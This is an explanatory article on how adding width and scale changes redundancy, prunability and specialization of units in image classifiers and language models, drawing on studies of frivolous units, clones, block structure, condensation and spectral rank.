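# How width and scale change redundancy and specialization among the internal units of neural networks

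## Units, width and what can happen when capacity is added

An artificial neural network is a program made of many small calculations arranged in layers. Each layer transforms a list of numbers and passes the result on. Training adjusts the network's parameters, mostly weights that set how strongly one number influences another, until the outputs fit the training data. A unit is a single component of the network whose activity researchers can measure or remove. A layer's width is the number of units in it, and a model's scale is its total number of parameters. What the extra units do in a wider or larger network affects how much of the network can be removed before performance suffers, and whether findings about the internal workings of a small model hold for a large one.

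### The parts

The simplest unit is the neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function to produce its activation. One common function, ReLU, turns every negative sum into zero. In image networks the usual unit is the convolutional channel, which applies one small set of weights at every position in the picture to map where its pattern occurs. Researchers can count a channel as one unit or as one unit per position. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) counted each position separately when they deleted units, but counted the whole channel as one unit when they looked for duplicates.

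Language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. Every layer then adds something to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Two sorts of layer add to it in turn. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and copy information from one token's vector to another's. A feed-forward layer is a bank of ordinary neurons that processes each token on its own. In outline:

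```
token → vector → + heads → + neurons → + heads → + neurons → … → a score for every possible next token
```

For a transformer, width can mean the number of neurons in a feed-forward layer or the number of dimensions of the residual stream. The two usually rise together, since a feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already added to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to 1.

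### What an added unit can become

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is French". A neuron added to a network may duplicate work that other neurons already do. In the strict case, a weighted sum of other units in its layer can reproduce its activity, and the neuron is called a redundant unit. It may instead be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features. Or it may specialize in one feature, domain or task, as groups of units can. A neuron that responds to one coherent feature is monosemantic.

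The usual explanation for mixing is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. But a mixed neuron doesn't prove superposition, because a rotation alone can produce one, as Shi, Li and colleagues point out in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). Suppose French text raises the activations of two neurons equally, while computer code raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. Both neurons respond to both features, even though the features' directions are at right angles and don't overlap.

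*Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) describes two ways to view a narrow network as a wide one, by copying its neurons or by padding it with neurons that are switched off, and argues that trained wide networks should not look padded. All the neurons in a layer start from random weights of the same kind and training treats them alike, so nothing makes any particular neuron switch off. This argument rules out a reserved block of idle neurons, but it seems weaker against idle neurons scattered through the layer, because chance could still leave some with almost nothing to do. A unit is prunable if researchers can remove it with almost no change in the output, whatever the reason.

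Several of these outcomes can occur in the same layer. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) describes features as competing for a limited set of neurons, so that at any given size some features have their own neuron, some share neurons and some are not represented. In the language and vision models measured, a selective group of neurons and a less selective group both grew in number with scale. A group can therefore grow while its share of all neurons falls. Researchers track this with a scaling exponent b, where the number of neurons in a group grows as the total number of neurons to the power b. The group's share shrinks if b is below 1. For example, if b is 0.5, a network with 100 times as many neurons has only ten times as many in that group.

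### Four neurons and four ways to measure them

Take a layer of four neurons, and suppose that five short texts produce these activations:

| Text | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French sentence | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Baseball report | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Line of Python code | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Weather forecast | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neurons A and B are copies, C responds to two unrelated features, and D responds to one.

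Correlation identifies A and B as copies because they rise and fall together, but it compares only two units at a time. If a fifth neuron's activity is always A plus D, its correlation is 0.46 with A and 0.75 with D, and neither figure looks much like duplication. The rank of the table is the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a weighted sum of the rest. It is 3 with or without the fifth neuron, which shows that the neuron is redundant. Real activations are noisy and rarely give exact sums, so researchers use principal component analysis to count how many directions account for most of the variation. Casper and colleagues let 5% of the variance go unexplained. A unit that varies little could fall within that 5% even if later layers depend on it heavily. The results also depend on which texts are used, since C would be a column of zeros without baseball or Python.

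Neither measure accounts for how the next layer uses a neuron's activity, so redundancy and robustness don't always go together. Suppose the next layer has to receive a value of 3 for French text. It could weight A by 1 and B by 0, in which case B can be pruned. It could also weight A by 10 and B by −9. The total is still 30 − 27 = 3, but deleting B changes it to 30, and deleting A changes it to −27. Casper and colleagues use a similar construction, with large weights that cancel, to prove that a network can be full of exact copies and still break when it loses one. Conversely, D is the only neuron that carries the recipe feature, but if all of its outgoing weights are zero, deleting it has no effect on the network's output.

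Ablation directly tests whether a network depends on a unit. Researchers switch the unit off, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average, and see what changes. The choice matters because zero is an arbitrary value, and later units may rely on the removed unit's average activity, as Wang, Variengien and colleagues explain in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They replaced activity with its average over similar sentences, which removes what varies between the sentences and keeps what they share.

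In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) place all interventions on a unit's signal on one scale, where +1 is the unit's normal signal, 0 is no signal either way, and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. Where a unit falls on this scale when it is set to zero or to its average depends on the data, so two ablations of the same unit may be different doses. They tested this on true-or-false questions in four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of 81 downstream units and directions, 68 changed their contribution nearly linearly with the dose. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights, which already opposed the signal in the intact model and opposed it less as it weakened.

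Ablating a unit can cause another unit that was counteracting it to stop, which looks from the outside like self-repair, where changes in the remaining units offset part of the damage. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019, that took over a job only after the main heads were removed. In both cases, ablation can understate what a unit was doing. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) make the same point about compressed models in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, where a small change in the output need not mean that the damaged computation is intact. Removing units one at a time can also make both of two copies look dispensable if either would suffice, so the model's dependence on them shows only when both are removed.

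A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a feature from a network's activations. On the toy layer, a probe for recipes would score perfectly by using D, even in the version where D affects nothing. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a probe detects a correlation, and the network may not use the information. A probe also finds only features that somebody thought to label. Shi and colleagues therefore put a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence, well below an experiment that alters the feature and measures the change in behaviour.

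The easiest way to interpret a unit is to read the inputs that activate it most. Someone who searched only sports pages this way would label C a baseball neuron. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found the same problem in a Google language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about what songs mean, those from Wikipedia described dated historical events, and those from a collection of novels showed a different pattern. Across four text collections, the neurons examined showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each. Readers also found a pattern in the top sentences for 82% of randomly chosen directions, compared with 80% of neurons.

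That comparison needs some care because its "neurons" were the 768 coordinates of BERT's final vector, not neurons inside a feed-forward layer. Elhage and colleagues argue that the coordinates of a residual stream have no special status, so one might expect random directions to do about as well. The warning about relying on one text collection still applies.

Using a computer to generate a neuron's ideal input can also mislead. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) repeats an example in which a neuron responds to images of random static, but the generated "optimal" image is a plain grey square.

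Experimenters can score selectivity exactly when they build the data themselves, because they then have a list of its clusters, which ordinary text lacks. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) uses artificial data in 50 clusters and computes the share of a neuron's activation energy that comes from the cluster it specializes in. A neuron that responds equally to all clusters scores 0.02, and one that responds to only a single cluster scores 1. On the toy layer, D would score 1 and C would score 0.5.

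### Why a bigger model is not just a wider one

Comparing a small published model with a large one rarely isolates the effect of width, because developers seldom change width alone. They have good reason to change depth (the number of layers) as well. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) derives a best ratio of width to depth for a language model, which depends on two coefficients, one for the error that comes from limited width and one for the error that comes from limited depth. A family of models that keeps to this ratio has to increase both together. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) treats a model's error as a sum of separate contributions from width, depth and the amount of training data, so a gap between two published models may come from any of them.

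Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI, removes part of the problem. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Pythia*, 2023) trained eight sizes of model on the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens each, and released 154 snapshots of each model from training. M stands for million parameters and B for billion. The learning rate sets the size of each training adjustment.

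| Pythia model | Layers | Stream dimensions | Heads per layer | Learning rate (×10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 8 | 10.0 |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 12 | 6.0 |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 3.0 |
| 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 3.0 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 2.0 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 1.6 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 1.2 |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 1.2 |

Depth does not rise steadily with model size. Between 410M and 1B, the width doubles while the number of layers falls from 24 to 16. The closest comparisons to a change in width alone are 410M with 1.4B and 2.8B with 6.9B, since the models in each pair have the same number of layers and heads. However, the larger model in each pair also has a different learning rate and more dimensions per head. The amount of training relative to model size differs too, because 300 billion tokens is about 4,300 per parameter for the smallest model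 and 25 for the largest.

With only one training run per size, differences between sizes may also be due to chance. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 runs with new random seeds, giving ten runs at each of five sizes, which is enough to distinguish some effects of size from chance. To separate the effects of width from those of parameter count, researchers have to train models for that purpose. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, did so by adding neurons while holding the number of non-zero parameters fixed.

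Meta AI's OPT family includes much larger models than Pythia. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) built models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters to roughly match OpenAI's GPT-3, whose weights outsiders could not examine. They released the models up to 66 billion parameters openly and offered the largest to researchers on request. OPT's neurons use ReLU, so an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero, which makes silent neurons easy to count. The family is less tightly controlled than Pythia. The amount of text per training step varies from 0.5 to 4 million tokens across the sizes, and the engineers lowered the largest model's learning rate by hand when its training became unstable. Gupta and colleagues sensibly use Pythia for the main comparison and OPT to check that the trend isn't peculiar to Pythia.

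### The indirect-object task

Comparing damage across model sizes also requires a task that small and large models both do well. In a popular one, indirect object identification, the model predicts the next word after text such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The answer is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Wang and colleagues used this task to trace a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a small set of connected units that together carry out an identifiable computation.

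The score is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities, so for this sentence

logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John").

A difference of zero means that the model gives both names the same probability, and each point multiplies the odds in favour of "Mary" by about 2.7. GPT-2 small averages 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, or odds of roughly 35 to 1, and gives the right name the higher probability 99.3% of the time. The right name's average probability is only 49% because other words can follow too. The difference shows damage long before the model starts choosing the wrong name, which a count of right answers would not. It does not detect changes that shift both names' scores by the same amount.

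Gupta and colleagues ran the task on the six Pythia models from 410M to 12B. The average logit difference was between 3.95 and 5.05 at every size, with no steady trend, and each model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one at least 99% of the time. A half-point drop in logit difference is therefore a similar fraction of the score in the smallest model as in the largest.

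## Image classifiers trained at widths from a quarter to four times the standard

Image classifiers are small enough for researchers to train one design at many widths while keeping its depth fixed. This separates the effect of width from that of depth, which change together in families such as Pythia. Casper and colleagues took this approach in *Frivolous Units*, first posted in 2019 and published in 2021, to find out what the extra units in wider networks were doing. In every design they widened, accuracy on new images stayed level or rose. This was puzzling because a network with far more parameters than training images can memorize them all, even with random labels, so a wider network might be expected to memorize more and do worse on new images.

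| Network | Training data | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron with one hidden layer | 1,000 artificial examples | 50 |
| AlexNet, scaled down | CIFAR-10 | until accuracy on held-out images peaked |
| ResNet56 | CIFAR-10 | 182 |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 90 |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 90 |

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and the experimenters used 45,000 of them for training. ImageNet has about a million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The experimenters multiplied the number of units in each layer by ¼, ½, 1, 2 and 4, and retuned the training settings for each width. Above its standard width, Inception-v3 was too big for their hardware, so they widened only one of its layers. The perceptrons were trained to imitate a random network with 32 hidden units, so their standard width of 128 was already more than the task needed.

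### Prunable and redundant units

"Frivolous" covers both prunable and redundant units. A prunable unit can be removed without changing any other weights, but removing a redundant unit may first require changing the remaining units' weights. For example, if unit j's activity is always γ times unit i's, adding γ times j's outgoing weights to i's compensates for removing j.

Casper and colleagues use three constructions to show that a network can gain either kind without the other. The constructions start from a narrow network whose last hidden layer has activities **u** and outgoing weights **w**, so its output is **w**·**u**. Each row below describes a network with twice as many units in that layer and exactly the same output.

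| Activities | Outgoing weights | More prunable units? | More redundant units? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **u**, **u** | **w**, 0 | yes | yes |
| **u**, **v** | **w**, 0 | yes | no |
| **u**, **u** | **w**/2 + η, **w**/2 − η | no | yes |

In the first network, the second copy of **u** is prunable because its outgoing weights are zero, and half of the layer is redundant because every unit has a duplicate. The second network has new units **v** that are unrelated to **u** and to one another. They are prunable because their outgoing weights are also zero, but no combination of other units could reproduce them. The third network works like the earlier example with weights of 10 and −9. The large number η cancels only while both copies are present, so deleting a unit shifts the output by roughly η times its activity, which can change the label.

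A wider network doesn't have to contain frivolous units. Suppose each example is a string of eleven ones and zeros, the first digit records whether the other ten contain an odd number of ones, and the correct label is the first digit. A network could solve this task with one hidden unit that copies the first digit. It could also use 1,024 hidden units, each recognizing a different pattern in the other ten digits, and none of them would be spare. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how wide networks use their units.

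### How the units were counted

The experimenters deleted units at random, because there were too many combinations to search for the largest set a network could lose. They estimated how many units they could delete before the network changed its label for 20% of the test images. They did this for three random selections and kept the highest count. This measures how well a network withstands random losses, which is a little different from counting idle units. A layer that averages many weak, similar signals would score well even though every unit contributes.

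To measure redundancy, they counted the principal components needed to explain all but 5% of the variance in each layer, so a layer of 100 units that needs 80 components has 20 redundant units. They averaged over layers, giving each equal weight. Looser thresholds, up to 50% of labels changed or 15% of variance unexplained, produced similar trends.

The gain g is the average factor by which a count grows when the width doubles. A gain of 2 keeps the share of frivolous units constant, and anything higher raises it. In terms of the scaling exponent b from the previous section, b is the base-2 logarithm of g, so a gain of 2.5 corresponds to an exponent of about 1.3. Here is what that gain does to a layer of 100 units, 20 of them redundant:

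| Units | Redundant | Not redundant | Redundant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 200 | 50 | 150 | 25% |
| 400 | 125 | 275 | 31% |

The first doubling of width adds 30 redundant units and 70 that are not redundant, so most of the new units do something the old ones could not, even though the redundant share rises. The number of redundant units can't keep growing 2.5-fold with each doubling, because by the eighth doubling a layer of 25,600 units would have about 30,500 redundant ones.

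Casper and colleagues argue that an untrained network should have a gain of exactly 2, so any higher gain would be an effect of training. The reasoning for prunable units is that, with random weights, every unit contributes equally on average, so removing a given percentage of units does the same damage at any width. The argument looks weaker for redundant units. In a perceptron with ten inputs, the sums that enter the hidden units can vary in only ten independent directions, however many units there are. ReLU adds further directions, but redundancy could still increase with width in very wide layers before any training.

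### What happened as the networks widened

The gain was above 2 except for redundant units in Inception-v3 and prunable units in ResNet56 trained on random labels. In both cases, the number of units of the other kind still grew faster than the network. Non-frivolous units also increased in every network, but with gains below 2, and in some perceptrons they barely increased. Layers differed in how many frivolous units they gained, with no consistent relation to depth. Widening a single Inception layer added frivolous units to that layer and left the other layers unchanged.

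Wide networks may do well on new images partly because they use only as much of their capacity as the task requires, leaving the other units frivolous. The random-label experiment is evidence against this being the full explanation. Networks of standard width or more memorized at least 99% of the meaningless labels, and their redundant units still more than doubled with each doubling of width, so frivolous units can evidently multiply in a network that has learned nothing useful.

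Explicit regularization, meaning techniques added to discourage memorization, had only modest effects. This was true of data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), dropout (switching off random units during training), weight decay (shrinking all weights towards zero) and all three together. Batch size and learning rate made no visible difference, nor did training ResNet18 further after it had converged. The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, did affect how much redundancy the perceptrons developed.

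Initialization mattered more. Before training, each weight gets a random value, and three common schemes give these values different variances:

| Scheme | Variance of the starting weights |
|---|---|
| LeCun | 1 / inputs |
| Glorot | 2 / (inputs + outputs) |
| He | 2 / inputs |

In the AlexNets, the initialization scheme affected which kind of frivolous unit increased with width. With Glorot initialization, wider networks better withstood the loss of a given percentage of units, while correlations between units in the last convolutional layer hardly rose. With He initialization, which starts from larger weights, correlations rose a great deal, but wider networks did not necessarily withstand deletion any better. Measuring only one kind of unit could therefore suggest that width adds spare capacity under one scheme but not the other. Drawing the weights from a uniform instead of a normal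 distribution gave much the same results, so the difference seems to come from the variance of the initial weights.

The effect of initial weight variance on redundancy differed between networks. In perceptrons with 10,000 inputs, the smallest starting weights produced the most redundancy, whereas in the AlexNets, larger starting weights were associated with more redundancy. Initialization hardly affected the results for perceptrons with only ten inputs.

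### Whether wider networks are harder to read

If a wide network is full of frivolous units, its units might also be harder to interpret. To test this, Casper and colleagues compared narrow and wide versions of two networks by generating the image that most activates each of eight units at each of 16 points across the two networks. They used smoothness, measured by how little neighbouring pixels differ, as a proxy for interpretability, although a smooth image is not necessarily meaningful. The narrow network's images were clearly smoother at five points, the wide network's at two, and the other nine showed no clear difference. The results lean towards the narrow networks but are not consistent.

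In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well people could understand individual units. Participants saw images that excite a unit strongly and images that excite it weakly, then judged which of two further images would excite it more. The study covered 767 units in nine models with 6.8 to 89 million parameters, including ResNet-50 and a wider version of it. With real photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest. Scores fell sharply when the two test images were less extreme, so the 80% overstates how well people understood the units. These results are better evidence than smoothness, and they also indicate that size alone doesn't make individual units clearer.

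### Last layers that contain several copies of themselves

Correlations and component counts show that a layer is redundant without showing how the duplication is arranged. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, looked at the arrangement in the last hidden layer. They kept a random subset of its neurons, silenced the rest and tested the network without retraining it. Small subsets improved quickly as neurons were added back. Beyond a critical size, improvement slowed to a particular rate:

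error of the subset − error of a large ensemble ∝ 1 / √(neurons in the subset)

Quadrupling the number of neurons halves the excess error. Averaging independent measurements of the same quantity reduces noise at the same rate, which suggested that the added neurons were further measurements of features the subset already had. A linear map could also reconstruct the whole layer almost perfectly from a subset above the critical size, and the small remaining errors were almost uncorrelated, which both supported this explanation. Doimo and colleagues call such a subset a clone.

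| Task | Width of the last layer | Neurons in a clone | Clones that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even handwritten digits | 512 | about 50 | about 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | about 100 | about 5 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 1,024 | about 200 | about 5 |

A clone is a set of neurons that together carry the same information as the full layer. The neurons in a clone can all differ from one another, so a search for matching pairs could miss it.

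Clones formed only when the network trained with weight decay and reached essentially zero error on its training images. In one CIFAR-10 network, the full layer reached zero training error at about epoch 160 (an epoch is one pass over the data), and its larger subsets followed over the next 20 epochs. When the same network trained without weight decay, no clones appeared. Widening only the last layer of a network that was too narrow to fit its training data didn't produce them either.

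No clones appeared on ImageNet, even in a ResNet50 with four times the standard width and 8,192 neurons in its last layer. Even half of those neurons could not replace the full layer. The network still misclassified about 8% of its training images.

These results and those of Casper and colleagues, who found growing numbers of frivolous units in ImageNet networks and in AlexNets trained without weight decay, can both hold because the two tests use different standards. A layer counts as partly redundant if even one of its units adds little, while a clone has to reproduce everything that matters in the layer. Casper and colleagues also averaged over many layers. An ImageNet network can therefore have a growing number of redundant units without having room for a second copy of its last layer.

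### Neighbouring layers that look the same

Duplication can also occur between layers. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained ResNets with up to ten times the standard width, and others with up to 164 layers, for 300 epochs on CIFAR-10. They compared layers using a score from 0 to 1 that is high when two layers represent the same pairs of images as similar. In the wider and deeper networks, long runs of consecutive layers had nearly identical representations, a pattern they named block structure.

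Block structure depended on the network's size relative to its training data. When the experimenters kept the design fixed and trained on fewer images, block structure appeared in narrower networks too. Inside a block, probes that predict an image's class improved little from one layer to the next, and deleting some of the block's layers barely reduced accuracy. Similar deletions reduced accuracy more in networks without block structure.

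*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022), a follow-up by the same team, traced the block structure to a small group of images that produced enormous activations. These images had blue backgrounds in one trained network and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its random starting point. Leaving the most extreme 10% of images out of the comparison removed the block structure in all three networks examined. A penalty during training that stopped any single component from dominating a layer also removed it, without reducing accuracy. So the layers looked alike largely because a few unusual images dominated the similarity score.

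Component counts have the same weakness. If a few blue images produce most of a layer's variance, a handful of components will account for 95% of it, and nearly every unit will count as redundant, regardless of how the units respond to ordinary images. Some of the redundancy measured in wide classifiers may come from this effect. Deletion counts are less vulnerable to it because each test image has only one label to change.

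### What later work confirmed and limited

Theorists have since studied the grouping of similar neurons, which they call condensation. Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, give a possible explanation. All neurons in a layer obey the same equation during training. If that equation has fewer stable end points than the layer has neurons, several neurons must end up at the same one. The number of groups usually rises during training as the network fits finer detail. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the last convolutional layer showed clear groups and the first showed much less grouping, which fits the earlier study's uneven results across layers.

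Xu and colleagues find that very small starting weights encourage condensation. This matches the results for the perceptrons with 10,000 inputs but not for the AlexNets. A likely reason for the mismatch is that as a layer gets wider, LeCun, Glorot and He initialization all shrink the starting weights at the same rate, differing only by a constant factor. The small initializations in condensation experiments shrink them much faster. In one example with 100 neurons, the starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.0001, compared with 0.1 under the usual square-root rule. Dropout also encourages condensation in small networks with ordinary starting weights, and this effect is stronger than the one dropout had on frivolous units in the AlexNets.

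Neurons can group together long after a network has fitted its data. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) reports an experiment with 200 neurons and weight decay in which the loss reached its minimum at epoch 447, but the neurons were still drawing together after epoch 16,000. This supports the finding that clones need weight decay and continued training. A measurement taken soon after convergence might therefore miss redundancy that develops later, although training ResNet18 for longer gave no sign of this.

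A more serious limit is the choice of what to count. Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, counted directions in the space of all a network's parameters. They ranked the directions by how much a small step along each changes the network's outputs, then found how many of the top-ranked ones they needed to restore its performance. In their first experiment, "student" networks of different widths learned to imitate a "teacher" of known width. While the student was narrower than the teacher, each added neuron brought 21 parameters and 10.8 needed directions, but once the student was wider, each added neuron brought only 1.7 needed directions.

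Pruning did not reveal this. Three pruning methods had to keep more and more parameters as the student grew wider than the teacher, even when the method removed whole neurons. Matveev and colleagues conclude that much of the redundancy is spread over combinations of parameters and does not correspond to individual units. Counts of prunable units would then understate how much of a wide network is redundant. However, the pruning methods did not include retraining, and refitting the output weights closed much of the gap. The networks were also trained without weight decay, and Doimo and colleagues found no clones under that condition, so redundancy may correspond more closely to individual units in networks trained with weight decay.

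On real images of handwritten digits, the number of directions needed kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, even though accuracy barely changed. Wider networks may therefore use their extra capacity even when it barely improves their test scores.

### Why language models may differ

Most of the classifiers above trained on a small set of images dozens or hundreds of times, and many reached zero training error. Language models usually train on most of their text only once or a few times. They also can't reach zero error in the same sense, because a sentence often has many reasonable continuations. Language models are therefore rarely large for their data and rarely fit their training set perfectly, two conditions that favoured duplication in classifiers.

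The number of classes also affects redundancy. Late in training, a classifier tends towards neural collapse, which *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) describes as the last-layer vectors for all images of a class shrinking to a single point. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and ten points, measured from their average, span at most nine dimensions. If a CIFAR-10 network collapsed completely, nine components would describe its last layer at any width, and any units beyond nine would be redundant. The full geometry of neural collapse is possible only if the number of classes is at most one more than the number of dimensions in the layer. The Pythia language models don't meet this condition, because they choose among tens of thousands of tokens using vectors of 512 to 5,120 dimensions.

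A language model also needs to keep track of more than the next token. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, took vectors from near the end of 14 language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and grouped them by the token that came next. Differences within groups made up 79–91% of the total variance in 13 of the models and 69% in the other. Under complete collapse, the vectors in each group would be identical and this share would be zero. Abrahao argues that the differences store information about the context. The share was 83% in the smallest Pythia model and 89% in the 6.9B model, whose vectors are eight times as wide, with no steady trend in between.

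This makes wholesale duplication of the kind found in CIFAR-10 networks less likely near the output of a language model. There could still be spare neurons elsewhere, which researchers can look for with deletion tests on large models. A share of variance also isn't enough to determine how many dimensions the context information occupies. To find that out, researchers would need to compare the full spectrum of components in language models that differ only in width.

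## Language models that differ only in width

In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) trained eight versions of each of three models from scratch, changing only the number of neurons in the feed-forward layers. The three models were built like Meta's LLaMA and had 70, 130 and 250 million parameters. Their feed-forward layers had d, 2d, 2.67d, 4d, 5d, 6d, 7d or 8d neurons, where d is the number of dimensions in the residual stream (512 in the smallest model, 768 in the other two). The wider versions still have more parameters, so the experiment separates width from depth but not from parameter count.

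### Two ways to count directions

The measurements start from the covariance matrix of a layer's activations over a batch of text. Each eigenvalue of this matrix is the variance along one principal component. Dividing the eigenvalues by their total gives shares p that add up to 1, and two formulas turn the shares into a count of directions:

hard rank = 1 / Σp²

soft rank = exp(−Σ p ln p)

The hard rank, also called the participation ratio, counts dominant directions, because squaring each direction's share of the variance makes small shares almost vanish. The soft rank is the exponential of the entropy of those shares and gives weak directions more weight. If the variance is spread evenly over k directions, both ranks equal k.

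Suppose a layer has four eigenvalues: 7, 1, 1 and 1. Their shares of the total are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so the hard rank is 1 / (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 1.9. The entropy of these shares is 0.94, so the soft rank is e^0.94 = 2.6. The last row below splits the three weak directions into thirty weaker ones.

| Shares of the variance | Hard rank | Soft rank |
|---|---|---|
| four of 25% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
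| one of 70%, three of 10% | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| one of 70%, thirty of 1% | 2.0 | 5.1 |

The split doubles the soft rank but barely changes the hard rank. As long as one direction holds 70% of the variance, the hard rank can't exceed 1/0.49, or about 2.04, however many weak directions the layer gains. The number of components needed to explain 95% of the variance, which Casper and colleagues used for image classifiers, would rise from 4 to 26.

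### How the counts grew with width

Jha and Reagen fitted a scaling exponent to each count. R² is the share of the variation that the fitted line accounts for.

| Model | Soft-rank exponent | R² | Hard-rank exponent | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.88 ± 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.45 ± 0.78 | 0.25 |
| 130M | 1.07 ± 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.60 ± 0.41 | 0.68 |
| 250M | 0.87 ± 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.41 ± 0.67 | 0.27 |

In the 130M model, doubling the width multiplies the soft rank by about 2.1 (2^1.07) and the hard rank by about 1.5 (2^0.60), so the number of dominant directions per neuron falls by about a quarter. Over the full range, from 768 to 6,144 neurons, the measured soft rank rose from 135 to 1,257 and the hard rank from 14 to 53. The widest layer therefore has fewer than one dominant direction per 100 neurons.

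Jha and Reagen call this tail-first growth, meaning that widening a layer mostly adds weak directions while the number of dominant ones levels off early. The hard-rank exponents are too uncertain to establish the levelling off. For the 70M and 250M models, the error ranges include both 0 (no growth) and 1 (growth in proportion to width). The 70M model's hard rank was 11 at widths d and 6d but 48 at 7d, which no smooth power law describes. The evidence for a gap between the two counts is stronger. In all three models, the soft rank was about ten times the hard rank in the narrowest version and more than twenty times in the widest.

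The exponents also depend on design details, such as where the model normalizes the vector (rescales it to a standard size). These models normalize before each layer. Moving this step to after each layer lowered the soft-rank exponents of the two smaller models to 0.71 and 0.82. With this change, the 250M model trained properly only at its narrowest width.

### Whether the weak directions are wasted

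Jha and Reagen infer from the spectra that wide feed-forward layers leave much of their capacity under-used, and they suggest pruning the weak directions. But their perplexity results give a reason to doubt this. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token, so a perplexity of 30 is equivalent to choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. As width increased from d to 6d, the 70M model's hard rank did not change, but its perplexity fell from 38.6 to 31.1. The 250M model's hard rank rose from 20 to 23, and its perplexity fell from 26.7 to 22.5. The extra neurons evidently helped, though perplexity can't show which directions were responsible.

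A follow-up makes this point more strongly. Jha and Reagen (2026), in *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, widened GPT-style models in the same way but used several optimizers. AdamW, a common choice for language models, sets the size of each weight's adjustment separately. Muon spreads each update evenly over the directions of a weight matrix, and Dion does so for a limited number of directions, here one sixteenth of them. These are the results for the 160M model:

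| Optimizer | Training steps | Hard-rank exponent | Perplexity at width d | Perplexity at 8d | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 6,000 | 0.29 | 38.2 | 32.4 | 15% |
| AdamW | 12,000 | 0.03 | 34.3 | 28.3 | 17% |
| Dion | 6,000 | 0.50 | 34.2 | 29.2 | 14% |
| Muon | 6,000 | 0.82 | 31.8 | 26.2 | 18% |

With longer AdamW training, the hard rank nearly stopped growing with width, yet the model gained almost as much from width as it did with Muon. Jha and Reagen correctly conclude that AdamW fails to turn added width into dominant directions, but the added width still helped, so the hard-rank exponent is a poor guide to how much a model benefits from more neurons. The shape of the spectrum may matter in other ways, since Muon reached a lower perplexity at every width.

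One reason is that a neuron's variance depends on how often its feature occurs. If a neuron outputs 1 when its feature is present and 0 otherwise, and the feature is present in a fraction q of tokens, the neuron's variance is q(1 − q). That is 0.25 for a feature present in half of tokens and about 0.001 for a feature present in one token in a thousand, a 250-fold difference. Yet the model may need the rare feature just as much when it occurs. If extra width goes to rare features, it should therefore appear as low-variance directions.

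A feature's difficulty, as well as its frequency, can affect how much of the variance it explains. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network that classifies inputs by an easy feature and a hard one, with a yes-or-no output for each. The easy feature explains more than 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the hard one explains only about 5%.

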